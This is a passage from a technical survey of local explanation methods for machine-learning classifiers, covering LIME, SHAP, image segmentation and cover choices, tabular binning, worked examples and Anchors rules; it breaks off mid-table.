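Most image classifiers need a complete grid of pixels, so a 0 can't leave a hole. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, write out what happens instead. For a pixel u in segment j, the copy has the value

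z_j · x_u + (1 − z_j) · r_u

Here z_j is the 1 or 0 for segment j, x_u is the original pixel and r_u is the same pixel in a replacement image. Ribeiro and colleagues described the covered segments as greyed out, but by default the LIME library fills each one with its own mean colour.

Covering segments in their mean colours, the default, can fail to hide anything. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) used a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they covered all the segments but one in their mean colours, the probability was still 77%. When they covered the same segments in black, it fell to 9%. In the 2024 version of the example, these probabilities were 84%, 78% and 15%, and giving each segment a random colour resulted in a probability of 56%. Mean colours turn the photograph into a coarse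 mosaic, and the dog's outline remains visible where segments follow the edges of objects.

Garreau and Mardaoui also show that, with a very wide kernel, a segment's weight is the average output over copies where the segment is visible, minus the average over copies where it is covered. If a segment is nearly uniform in colour, covering it with its mean colour barely changes the image, so the segment's weight is close to zero however much the classifier relies on it.

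Sokol and Flach therefore question a well-known demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME's summary showed that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow covered with its mean colour becomes an off-white patch that still looks like snow. The objection is weaker if the snow was covered with grey, as the original paper describes.

Sokol and Flach also tested 11 ways of covering segments on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with a network called Inception v3. They divided each photograph into between 5 and 40 segments, covered random subsets of increasing size, and computed the squared difference between the network's probabilities before and after. For the 2020 dog example, this difference is 0.004 with mean colours and 0.55 with black. Mean colours changed the output least across the photographs, and the gap widened with more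 segments, because smaller segments are more uniform. Black, white, red, green, blue and pink all gave nearly the same average results. The choice of colour can still matter for a particular picture, since white would hide little in a snowy scene and blue could suggest sky or water.

### When the cover itself changes the prediction

The classifier may be responding to the black patches themselves, so a bigger change in the output doesn't always mean better removal. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain scan in which a network correctly detected a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the network predicted "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A surrogate fitted to copies blacked out in this way would treat those irrelevant parts as evidence for a tumour.

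Researchers call this missingness bias. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on intact inputs, p(c), and on masked ones, p′(c):

bias = Σ p′(c) log( p′(c) / p(c) ), summing over the classes c

If a classifier finds tumours in half of the intact scans and a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.5), or 0.19. The bias would be zero if the proportions stayed the same. Some of the shift may be legitimate, since random masks cover some tumours, but the skew towards "healthy" persisted when Sridhar and colleagues left the central patches unmasked, where tumours are most likely to be.

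Their remedy, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and applies a linear correction to its output scores. For two classes, the correction has only six adjustable numbers, which they fit so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the classifier's prediction on the intact input. On brain scans, this improved the rankings produced by LIME and by SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, as measured by whether the top-ranked features are enough to sustain the prediction. One drawback is that the correction is fitted to predict "tumour" even on copies where the mask covers the tumour. Another is that the resulting summary describes the corrected classifier instead of f.

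Vision transformers, a newer kind of classifier, can do without a cover because they process an image as a set of separate patches and can run with some of them left out. Sokol and Flach's claim that vision models cannot handle missing pixels is therefore true of convolutional networks but not of transformers. In the examples in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), transformers still classified the images correctly after the masked patches were removed, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network, misclassified the masked images. The hidden patches do have to be left out of the transformer's input. The network in Sridhar and colleagues' brain scan example was also a transformer, but it received the black patches as part of its input.

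*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about pictures. It blocks the model's attention to the absent patches and words, on the grounds that even black pixels carry information. The paper leaves out inpainting, which fills a gap with plausible content, because the result would depend on the inpainting model. Blocking attention requires access to the model's internals, so an analyst who can only send inputs and read outputs still has to choose what to cover the absent parts with.

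### How finely to divide the image

Dividing an image too finely weakens the weights even when the cover works perfectly. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape lies across four segments, each with an even chance of being covered in black. If a given segment is visible, the other three are too in one copy out of eight, and the detector outputs 1. If that segment is covered, the output is always 0, so its weight is about 1/8. In general, if a shape is spread over p segments, each gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1), whereas a single segment containing the whole shape would get a weight of 1. Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's weights for an image of a handwritten digit closely matched this result.

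If the division is too coarse, a small but decisive detail shares a segment with its surroundings. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. Many of the scans have identification codes, small details that reveal the type, and earlier research had found that classifiers exploit them. Telnoff and colleagues compared ordinary superpixels with rectangles drawn around the text by character-recognition software, and with plain grids. They covered absent segments in black.

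| Segments | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The insertion score tracks the prediction as segments of a masked page are uncovered, from most to least important. A high score means the top-ranked segments quickly restore the prediction. The deletion score tracks the prediction as segments are covered in the same order, and a low score is better. Text boxes did best on three of the four measures.

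Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. In 15 of them, the summary with text boxes ranked the identification code first. With SLIC, the code was among the top five segments in only five of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. Someone looking at the SLIC summaries would probably have missed the shortcut.

The table only partly supports Telnoff and colleagues' explanation that the better results come from segments that match the structure of the page. The most stable summaries came from a grid of 16 rectangles that ignores the text, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made the summaries less stable than those from SLIC. Much of the stability seems to come from having fewer segments, since LIME then has fewer weights to estimate from the same number of copies. The insertion scores and the identification codes are better evidence that the shape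 of the segments matters too.

A plain grid is not always a good choice. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, compared more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their score is the average class probability when they cover the least important pixels first, minus the average when they cover the most important first. Replacing a grid with SLIC raised LIME's score from 15.0% to 17.4%. Changing the formula for computing importance, which research papers usually concentrate on, had less effect. With SLIC segments, LIME and three other formulas all scored between 17.1% and 18.0%. Pihlgren and Främling warn that nobody knows how well scores like theirs reflect usefulness to people.

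Another option is to use a second neural network to find the objects. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) used Segment Anything, a model trained to outline objects in images, and let the user split an important object into its parts, such as a car into doors and windshield. They tested this method on 100 photographs against four older algorithms, adjusted to produce similar numbers of segments. Removing the highlighted segments changed the classifier's prediction for 72 photographs, compared with 44 for the best older algorithm. Part of this advantage may come from the size of the highlighted area, which averaged 17% of the image with the new method and 12% to 15% with the others. In the reverse test, which keeps only the highlighted segments, the prediction stayed the same for 77 photographs with the new method and 79 with one of the older algorithms.

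The 87 people in Knab and colleagues' user study also preferred the object segments, rating them 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the runner-up. But people recognise objects easily whether or not the classifier uses them. If a classifier relies on a texture that covers half a dog and part of the sofa, no combination of whole objects matches that area. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that intuitive explanations may not reflect how a model works, and that their method may do worse than traditional segmentation where finding meaningful features takes specialist knowledge.

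### Value ranges in tables

A table has no obvious parts to remove, because an applicant always has some income and most tabular classifiers need a value in every column. The usual solution is to divide each numerical column into ranges and count a feature as "present" when its value falls in the same range as the explained input's value. For a categorical column, such as type of employer, the feature is present only when the category is the same.

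In Sokol and Flach's example, the cut points are 5 and 7 and the value being explained is 6.5. Any value from 5 up to 7 becomes 1, while 4 and 9 both become 0, although they lie on opposite sides of the range.

Suppose the classifier returns a probability of 0.9 below 5, 0.5 between 5 and 7, and 0.1 above 7. If equal numbers of copies fall below 5 and above 7, the average output for "absent" is 0.5, the same as for "present", and the feature gets a weight of zero despite its large effect on the output. If three quarters of the absent copies are below 5, the average for "absent" is 0.7 and the same classifier gives a weight of −0.2. If three quarters are above 7, the weight is +0.2.

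Sokol and Flach prove more generally that the weights of an ordinary linear surrogate depend only on how many copies share each row of ones and zeros and on the classifier's average output for those copies. They point out that someone could therefore manipulate a summary by adding valid copies in well-chosen places. In the example with a weight of zero, the surrogate's R² is also zero while the classifier's outputs range from 0.1 to 0.9, so an analyst who checks both can tell that the encoding has lost information.

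With more columns, the encoding merges more cases. Three columns with four ranges each divide the data into 64 boxes. Encoding each column as a one or a zero leaves only eight groups, and 27 of the boxes share the row 000.

### Turning a row back into a record

Once the segments and the cover are fixed, a row of ones and zeros for a photograph corresponds to exactly one image, but a row for a table corresponds to many records. To turn a 0 back into a number, the software picks one of the other ranges at random and draws a value from it, for example from a bell curve fitted to the training data in that range. A 1 also requires a draw, because it only means that the value is within a particular range, such as 5 to 7.

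The same row can therefore give different classifier outputs. In the example, a 0 might become 4 and give 0.9, or become 9 and give 0.1. If each is equally likely, the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.4, so their average has a standard error of 0.04 over 100 such copies and 0.008 over 2,500. As the number of copies grows, the weight varies less and converges to zero.

Sokol and Flach recommend working in the other direction. The analyst draws complete records, runs the classifier on them, then encodes them and stores each record with its row. This avoids the random reconstruction, although 4 and 9 still get the same code. Because the records no longer come from switching features of x on and off, the analyst has to make sure that they are near x.

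### Where to put the cut points

LIME's default cut points are quartiles, which put a quarter of the training records in each range. They depend on how the data are distributed, not on the classifier's output. If a quarter of the bank's applicants earn under 38,000, our applicant's range is "under 38,000", even if the classifier's output changes sharply at 33,000. Sokol and Flach also object to using the same quartiles for every applicant, which they compare to dividing one photograph into segments and reusing the outlines on another.

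They propose choosing cut points from the classifier's own predictions near x, so that each range contains inputs the classifier treats alike. One measure of this is Gini impurity:

Gini = Σ p(c) (1 − p(c)), summing over the classes c

Here p(c) is the share of records in the range that belong to class c. If the classifier refuses half the people earning under 38,000 and accepts the other half, the impurity of the range is 0.5. If the people it refuses are exactly those earning under 33,000, an extra cut at 33,000 gives two ranges with an impurity of zero. A decision tree searches for such cuts automatically.

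Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartiles on four datasets, and the trees produced purer boxes with fewer of them. On Boston house prices, a tree with 80 boxes did better than quartiles with 441, and on a diabetes dataset a tree with 224 did better than quartiles with 428. The comparison favours the trees, because Sokol and Flach scored the boxes on the quantity that trees are built to minimise, using the same data they had fitted the trees to. They also used the true labels instead of a classifier's predictions, which they say does not affect the experiment's validity.

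With cut points chosen this way, an applicant who mistook the edge of an income band for the bank's own threshold would be less wrong. But these cut points may be less convenient to read, since an analyst might prefer "under 35,000" to "under 33,417". More cuts don't necessarily help. As long as every range except the applicant's own becomes a 0, the two edges around the applicant's value matter most, and Sokol and Flach recommend at most three ranges per column.

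### Features grouped by experts

A table with many overlapping columns causes a different problem. If five columns measure unemployment in slightly different ways, a short summary may mention one somewhat arbitrarily and omit the rest. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) groups such columns into "concepts". An expert can define the groups, or software can group columns whose correlation is at least 0.9 in either direction.

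Renard and colleagues tested this on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, which the dataset's documentation sorts into eight groups such as housing, prices and the labour market. A random forest predicted whether unemployment would fall. They imitated the forest with a decision tree that tests several conditions at each branching point, and required all the conditions at one point to use indicators from the same group. A reader can then follow the tree by group, for example from the labour market to housing, and look at the individual indicators where necessary. The tree covers the whole classifier, but the path for one month also summarises the prediction for that month.

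Grouping caused little loss of fidelity when each branching point used several questions. With three questions, the tree with expert groups agreed with the forest on 76% of held-out months, compared with 72% for an ungrouped tree built by TREPAN, an older algorithm. With one question, the figures were 65% and 74%. The results varied by up to nine percentage points between test rounds, and Renard and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They relied on expert judgement, not a user study, to assess whether the grouped trees were easier to understand.

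Groups can also serve as parts in a present/absent encoding. Sokol and Flach suggest merging all the segments of a photograph's background into one part, even if they don't touch. The summary can then show whether the background matters, but not which piece of it matters.

### Questions the features cannot answer

The choice of parts limits what a summary can show, as with Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Suppose an analyst explains one of its predictions by covering different image segments in copies of the photograph. If each covered segment is filled with its mean colour, every copy is still entirely sepia, so the output stays the same and all the weights are zero. If the covered segments are black, the output may fall as more of the photograph disappears, giving every segment some credit. The first summary suggests that nothing in the picture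 matters and the second that everything does, but neither shows that the classifier is responding to colour.

To test whether colour matters, the analyst would have to add a feature for the tone of the whole photograph, with 1 meaning the original sepia and 0 meaning a conversion to neutral grey. The surrogate could then give that feature a large weight. But the analyst has to suspect that tone matters before adding the feature, and a summary made of image segments gives little reason to suspect it.

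Other encodings have similar gaps. An encoding with one position per word can't represent the effect of word order. With Telnoff and colleagues' text boxes, a summary can't attribute any of the classifier's output to a logo or a ruled line outside the boxes. And because a 0 only removes something from x, a summary for a film review can show that "dull" lowered the score, but not that adding "brilliant" would have raised it.

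## Summaries as weighted lists of features

A weighted list gives each summary feature one number, which is positive if the feature raises the classifier's output near the explained input and negative if the feature lowers it. The best-known methods are LIME, which calculates the numbers by regression, and SHAP, which calculates them using a method from game theory.

### How LIME fits the list

The algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues published begins as described earlier: it draws N altered copies, records the classifier's output on each and weights them with the proximity kernel. It then produces a list of K features in two steps:

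1. Choose K features with the Lasso, a kind of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.
2. Fit the weights of those K features by weighted least squares, leaving out all the others.

Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every possible set of K. For ten image segments out of 100, there are about 17 trillion sets. The Lasso avoids this search by adding a penalty on the size of the weights:

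minimise Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + λ Σ |w_j|

Here z is a copy and z′ is its row of ones and zeros. The left-hand sum runs over the copies and the right-hand sum over the features. If λ is large enough, every weight is zero. As λ falls, features enter the list, usually one at a time, until there are K of them. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the chosen features towards zero, so LIME discards those weights and fits new ones without a penalty.

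The running time depends on N and on how long each query takes. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees using 5,000 copies, while explaining one prediction of an image classifier took around ten minutes. Han and colleagues point out that implementations of LIME don't seem to hold back any copies for testing the surrogate, so the surrogate can overfit when there are few copies.

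### "Not bad film" worked out by hand

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "not bad film" a 0.9 probability of being a positive review. The probability is 0.1 with only "bad" present, 0.3 with only "not", and 0.4 with neither word. "Film" has no effect.

Three words give eight possible rows. If all eight have equal weight, each word is present in half of them, and its presence is unrelated to the presence of the others. The least-squares weight of a word is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it:

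- "not": (0.9 + 0.3)/2 − (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.35
- "bad": (0.9 + 0.1)/2 − (0.3 + 0.4)/2 = 0.15
- "film": 0.425 − 0.425 = 0

The intercept is the average output minus half of each weight, which is 0.175. For the full sentence, the surrogate predicts 0.175 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.675, while the classifier outputs 0.9. The surrogate is off by 0.225 on each of the four combinations of "not" and "bad". The squared errors add up to 0.2025 and the squared deviations from the mean to 0.3475, so R² is about 0.42.

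If K were 1, the Lasso would drop "bad" and keep "not". The penalty needed to reduce the weight of "bad" to zero also reduces the weight of "not" from 0.35 to 0.20, and the refit restores it to 0.35.

The low R² comes from the two words working only together. With 1 for a word that is present and 0 for one that is absent, the classifier is exactly

f = 0.4 − 0.1 not − 0.3 bad + 0.9 (not × bad)

"Not" and "bad" each lower the probability of a positive label when they appear without the other, but together they raise it by a lot. The list has no term for the interaction between the two words, so the pair's effect is spread over their individual weights, and "bad" gets a small positive weight. Treating "not bad" as a single feature would solve the problem in this case.

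With its actual settings for text, LIME can give a nonzero weight to a word that has no effect on the classifier. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived formulas for the word weights that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows. The text sampler deletes at least one word from each copy, and the default kernel gives a weight of 0.76 to copies missing one of three words, 0.24 to copies missing two, and almost nothing to the empty text. For our sentence, the formulas give word weights of +0.43 for "not", +0.23 for "bad" and −0.16 for "film", the word with no effect. "Film" gets a negative weight because the only copy that contains both "not" and "bad" is the one without "film". The problem is much smaller in longer texts, because an irrelevant word's weight shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of distinct words.

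### Shapley values and SHAP

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Here the members are words, and the winnings are the change in the classifier's output as words join an empty text. The output starts at 0.4. If "not" joins before "bad", the output goes from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.9, so "not" contributes −0.1 and "bad" contributes +0.6. If "bad" joins first, the output goes from 0.4 to 0.1 to 0.9, so "bad" contributes −0.3 and "not" contributes +0.8. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the possible orders:

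- "not": (−0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.35
- "bad": (0.6 − 0.3)/2 = 0.15

"Film" contributes nothing whenever it joins. The values add up to 0.5, which is exactly the difference between 0.9 and 0.4.

For M features, with v(S) as the output when only the features in the set S are present, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over all sets S that leave out i

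The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They wanted the weights to have three properties. Local accuracy means that the intercept and the weights add up to the classifier's output at x. Missingness means that a feature absent from x gets no weight. Consistency means that if the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its weight does not fall. They showed that only Shapley values have all three properties. In our example, LIME's surrogate lacks local accuracy because it predicts 0.675 instead of the classifier's 0.9.

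Lundberg and Lee also proved that a regression like LIME's returns Shapley values if it uses no complexity penalty and the right kernel. For a row with k ones, the kernel is

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of rows with k ones. The weight is infinite for the full input and for the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both. With ten features, a row with one or nine ones has a weight of 0.1 and a row with five has a weight of 0.0014. A copy with a single word left therefore counts as much as a copy with a single word missing, whereas LIME's kernel gives the nearly empty copy much less weight.

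The equal-weight fit and the Shapley calculation both average a word's contribution over the sets of other words that might be present. The equal-weight fit gives every set the same weight, while the Shapley calculation gives every set size the same total weight. When only two words matter, "bad" is present half the time under either weighting, so both methods give "not" 0.35. The methods give different results when three or more words interact. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. Each word then contributes only when the other two are present, which happens in one set out of four, so the equal-weight fit gives it 0.25. But each word comes last in a third of the orders in which the three can be added, so its Shapley value is 0.33.

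SHAP also defines absence differently, by averaging the classifier's output over the values a feature could take rather than deleting or covering the feature. In principle this is the observational version described earlier, but the usual shortcut treats the features as independent. An exact calculation needs every possible row, which is over a million for 20 features, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of rows too.

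### What determines LIME's weights

Damien Garreau and co-authors have worked out, for tables, text and images, the weights that LIME converges to as the number of samples grows. Their analyses leave out the step that selects K features. In all three cases, if a classifier is the sum of two others, its list of weights is the sum of their lists, so the list for a random forest is the average of the lists for its trees.

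#### Tables

Suppose a bank's classifier lowers the probability of default by 0.004 for every extra 1,000 of income, whatever else is in the application. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that LIME's default weight for such a feature is its slope times a difference, namely the average value among copies in the applicant's own band minus the average over the other bands. If the average incomes in the four bands are 30,000, 44,000, 56,000 and 78,000, the lowest band's average is about 29,300 below the average of the others, so every applicant in that band gets a weight of +0.117 for income, however much they earn.

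For an applicant in a middle band, the bands on either side can cancel out, as in the earlier example with cut points at 5 and 7. In one of the paper's experiments, the classifier was linear in ten features, each with values spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bands per feature, the weights were clearly different from zero. With five, the same input fell in the middle band of every feature and all ten weights were close to zero, although the classifier had not changed.

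The kernel width has no effect on these weights if the classifier is linear. For other classifiers, it can change a weight's sign, as it did for one feature of a model fitted to wine data. Because a narrow kernel also shrinks the weights towards zero, the paper recommends large widths. At a very large width, the weight is the difference between the average for copies inside the applicant's band and the average for copies outside it, similar to the weight for an image segment. This difference is easy to interpret, but LIME is least local at that width.

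An earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, weighted the copies by their actual distance from x instead of by how many bands they differ in. With a linear classifier, each feature's weight was then proportional to its entry in the gradient, but the constant of proportionality differed between features. For the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, LIME gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel width of 1, although the two slopes are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the weight of x₂ was zero.

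A very narrow kernel centres the weighted copies on x, and a very wide one centres them on the average of the data. As the width grows, the centre moves from x to that average and may pass through the exact middle of the band that contains x. At that width, copies inside the band have the same average value as copies outside it, so a linear classifier gives both groups the same average output. Choosing this width, by accident or on purpose, can therefore remove an important feature from the list.

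#### Text

Many text classifiers represent a document by TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. Mardaoui and Garreau found that when a classifier is a weighted sum of these scores, LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's score and its coefficient in the classifier. The factor is above 1 because the scores are rescaled to a fixed total length, so deleting some words raises the scores of those that remain.

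They also tested a small decision tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything". On a review with 35 distinct words, LIME gave these three words large weights, with the largest for "food", and gave the others weights near zero. Kernel width can still matter. In another example, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default width is 0.25.

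The guarantee behind these formulas is weak because the number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. In the experiments, however, 5,000 copies were enough for a close match.

#### Images

For a classifier that is a weighted sum of pixel values, Garreau and Mardaoui showed that a segment's weight is a sum over its pixels. Each pixel contributes the classifier's coefficient times the difference between the pixel's original value and its value in the covered image. The kernel width has no effect. For smooth classifiers, this result suggested a link with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from the covered image to the original and multiplies it by each pixel's change.

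One comparison of LIME with integrated gradients measured the overlap between their five highest-ranked segments, dividing the number of segments on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for one with 12 layers, and 0.35 for Inception V3, a much larger network. Two random lists would overlap by about 0.05. The link between the two methods does not hold for random forests, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

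### One family of methods, different lists

Han and colleagues showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear function to the classifier. The methods differ in the altered inputs they use and in whether they match the classifier's outputs or its slopes.

| Method | Altered inputs | What the fit matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus random noise | Slopes |
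| Plain gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | x scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | x scaled by a factor close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Features switched off, exponential kernel | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Features switched off one at a time | Outputs |

Some well-known methods, such as Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from a network's inner layers, don't fit this scheme.

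The no-free-lunch theorem is proved by finding an input where a given summary is far off and building a neighbourhood that includes it. The phrase "not bad film" is short enough to show every possibility. Occlusion gives "not" a weight of 0.8, because deleting it lowers the classifier's output from 0.9 to 0.1, and gives "bad" a weight of 0.6. The table compares what each list implies for the four combinations of words.

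| Words present | Classifier | Equal-weight LIME | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| only "not" | 0.3 | 0.525 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| only "bad" | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.4 | 0.175 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

Occlusion is exact when one word is deleted but off by 0.9 when both are. Shapley values are exact for the full and the empty text, but off by 0.45 when only one of the two words is left. The equal-weight fit is off by 0.225 on every combination, and no weighted list can have a smaller worst error. For any weighted sum, the predictions for "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as the predictions for "only not" and "only bad". The classifier's totals are 1.3 and 0.4, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 0.9, and at least one error must be 0.225 or more.

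When methods give different lists for the same prediction, researchers call it the disagreement problem. Han and colleagues describe it as common in practice, and write that practitioners fall back on rules of thumb such as personal preference. Part of the disagreement comes from treating numbers that measure different things as if they measured the same thing. For our applicant, who earns 31,000 when the average is 52,000, the gradient for income is −0.004 per 1,000. The Shapley value for a linear classifier with independent features is the slope times the distance from the average, which is +0.084, and LIME's weight was +0.117. All three are right even though their signs differ, because the gradient describes the effect of a small rise in income, the Shapley value compares the applicant with the average applicant, and LIME's weight compares one income band with the others.

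Han and colleagues choose between methods using the requirement that fitting a simple enough classifier must return the classifier itself. This is a sensible minimum, but it only tests methods on classifiers simple enough to need no summary. Two methods can both meet it and still disagree about a neural network.

### What a list leaves open

A second classifier could be truly additive, with an output of 0.4, plus 0.35 if "not" is present, plus 0.15 if "bad" is present. Like the original, it gives "not bad film" a probability of 0.9 and has Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.15. Deleting "not" lowers its output to 0.55, so the review stays positive, but the same deletion lowers the original classifier's output to 0.1. Someone who has only the prediction and the list can't tell whether deleting "not" would make the review negative.

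The list narrows down the possible outputs a little. If "film" has no effect, the output for "not" alone must be 0.2 above the output for "bad" alone, because that is the difference between the two words' Shapley values. But the output for "bad" alone could still be anything from 0 to 0.8.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a general test. A user starts with a set of functions that the classifier might be. Learning the prediction at x rules some of them out, and the explanation is informative only if it rules out more. The paper concludes that common explanation methods are uninformative when the user assumes little or nothing about the classifier, and become informative once the user can assume that it is simple or robust. For example, if we knew that our sentiment classifier was additive, the list would determine its output on every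 combination of words.

The paper also conjectures, informally, that a classifier has useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. If true, this would undermine the idea of describing a complex classifier one neighbourhood at a time. But the conjecture concerns every input, and a classifier could still be simple around many inputs and complicated around others.

Reporting R² with the list can supply some of the missing information. The equal-weight fit has an R² of 1 for the additive classifier and 0.42 for the original, so the reader can tell the two classifiers apart. However, R² measures the fit only on the copies the analyst tried.

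### Sparse local models that make the prediction themselves

Some recent work uses the Lasso to build local models that replace the complex model's prediction instead of summarising it. In *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) fit a new linear model for each input, using a flexible "teacher" model. They fit it mainly to real outcomes in the training data, not to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. As with LIME, they still have to choose the neighbours and the features.

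A training record counts as a near neighbour if the teacher's prediction for it is similar to its prediction for x:

weight of record j ∝ exp(−(t(x_j) − t(x))² / s²)

Here t is the teacher's prediction and s² is the variance of its predictions. Because this distance has only one dimension, it still works with thousands of columns. However, two loan applicants can have the same predicted risk for different reasons, such as a low income and a very large request. The resulting list therefore describes people at similar risk, whose applications may look nothing like x. The method also adds the teacher's prediction for x to the data as an extra record, which keeps the linear model close to the teacher at x. The attention lasso, a related method from 2025, takes its weights from a random forest and blends each local model with one fitted to all the data.

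Craig and colleagues compared their method with a single Lasso model on each of 17 regression datasets. When the teacher was TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables, the local models were more accurate than the single Lasso on all 17 and recovered a median of 94% of the teacher's advantage over it. For predicting the fuel economy of cars, the squared error was 10.81 for the single Lasso, 5.25 for the teacher and 5.59 for the local models. The method extends to classifiers through logistic regression, but these benchmarks don't test that.

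Their check on the list itself would be useful for other methods too. They refit each local model 100 times, adding a little random noise to the objective each time, and count how often each feature stays in the list. For one car with seven listed features, weight and model year stayed in every time, the number of cylinders 75% of the time, and horsepower 70%. They also prove a limit on how much changing one training outcome can alter these frequencies. The limit gets tighter with more noise and, for a teacher trained on other data, with more records near x. More noise also makes the predictions worse, so they use the largest amount that keeps the median error within 5% of the original.

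The check matters most when there are many features. Craig and colleagues started with 17,322 other genes to predict the activity of the gene BRCA1 in breast tumours. The median local model used 94 of them, and typically only about 15 stayed in the model more than 90% of the time. A list of 94 genes is hard even for a specialist to read, and a little noise could have changed most of its entries.

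## Summaries as rules, trees and contrasting cases

A summary made of conditions can express the interaction between "not" and "bad" in "not bad film", which a weighted list can't. For example, if the text contains both words, the class is positive. Conditions can form a single rule or a small decision tree, or they can be left implicit in a contrasting case, which is a similar input that the classifier puts in a different class.

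### Rules that hold with high probability

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed a method that returns one rule. The explained input x has to meet all the rule's conditions, and the conditions have to be almost enough to fix the class, whatever happens to the other features. Two numbers describe a rule A, and both depend on the sampler that makes the altered copies:

precision(A) = the share of copies meeting A that get the same class as x

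coverage(A) = the share of all copies that meet A

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least 0.95, the threshold used throughout the paper. If several rules qualify, the best has the highest coverage. Precision and coverage are easy to work out by counting for "not bad film", with all eight combinations of words equally likely and a cut-off of 0.5 between the classes.

| Words the rule requires | Precision | Coverage |
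|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 1 |
| "film" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "bad" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | 0.25 |
| All three | 1 | 0.125 |

The anchor is therefore "not" and "bad". Adding "film" would halve the coverage and gain nothing. A different sampler would give different numbers. For example, the one in *Anchors* replaces the words it doesn't keep with similar words of the same part of speech instead of deleting them, so a copy that keeps only "not" might read "not good film".

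A 30-word input allows over a billion rules, too many to check, so the search starts from the empty rule and adds one condition at a time. In each round, it extends the current rules by every condition that x meets and keeps the ten extensions that seem most precise. To limit queries, it chooses them with KL-LUCB, an algorithm for picking the best of several options whose values are uncertain. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each rule's precision. It repeatedly draws new copies for the rule that looks best and for the rival with the highest upper bound, and stops when the rival's upper bound is within 0.1 of the best rule's lower bound. A rule qualifies as an anchor once its lower bound is above 0.95. The search discards any rule with less coverage than the best anchor so far, because adding conditions cannot increase coverage.

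With 95% confidence, the rule holds for at least 95% of the sampler's copies. This guarantee doesn't extend to inputs that the sampler rarely produces. High precision also means little if nearly all the copies have the same class. If 95% of them do, a rule with one irrelevant condition has a precision of 0.95.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors carry over to real records by simulating users. The users saw the explanation of one record and applied it to others in a test set. With an anchor, they made a prediction only where the rule applied. A LIME list has no stated limits, so one simulated user applied it everywhere. Another applied it only when the list gave a probability above a threshold, which the researchers tuned on the test set until the precision matched that of the anchors. Real users could not do this tuning. These are the results for neural networks:

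| Data | Precision, anchor | Precision, LIME everywhere | Coverage, anchor | Coverage, LIME with tuned threshold |
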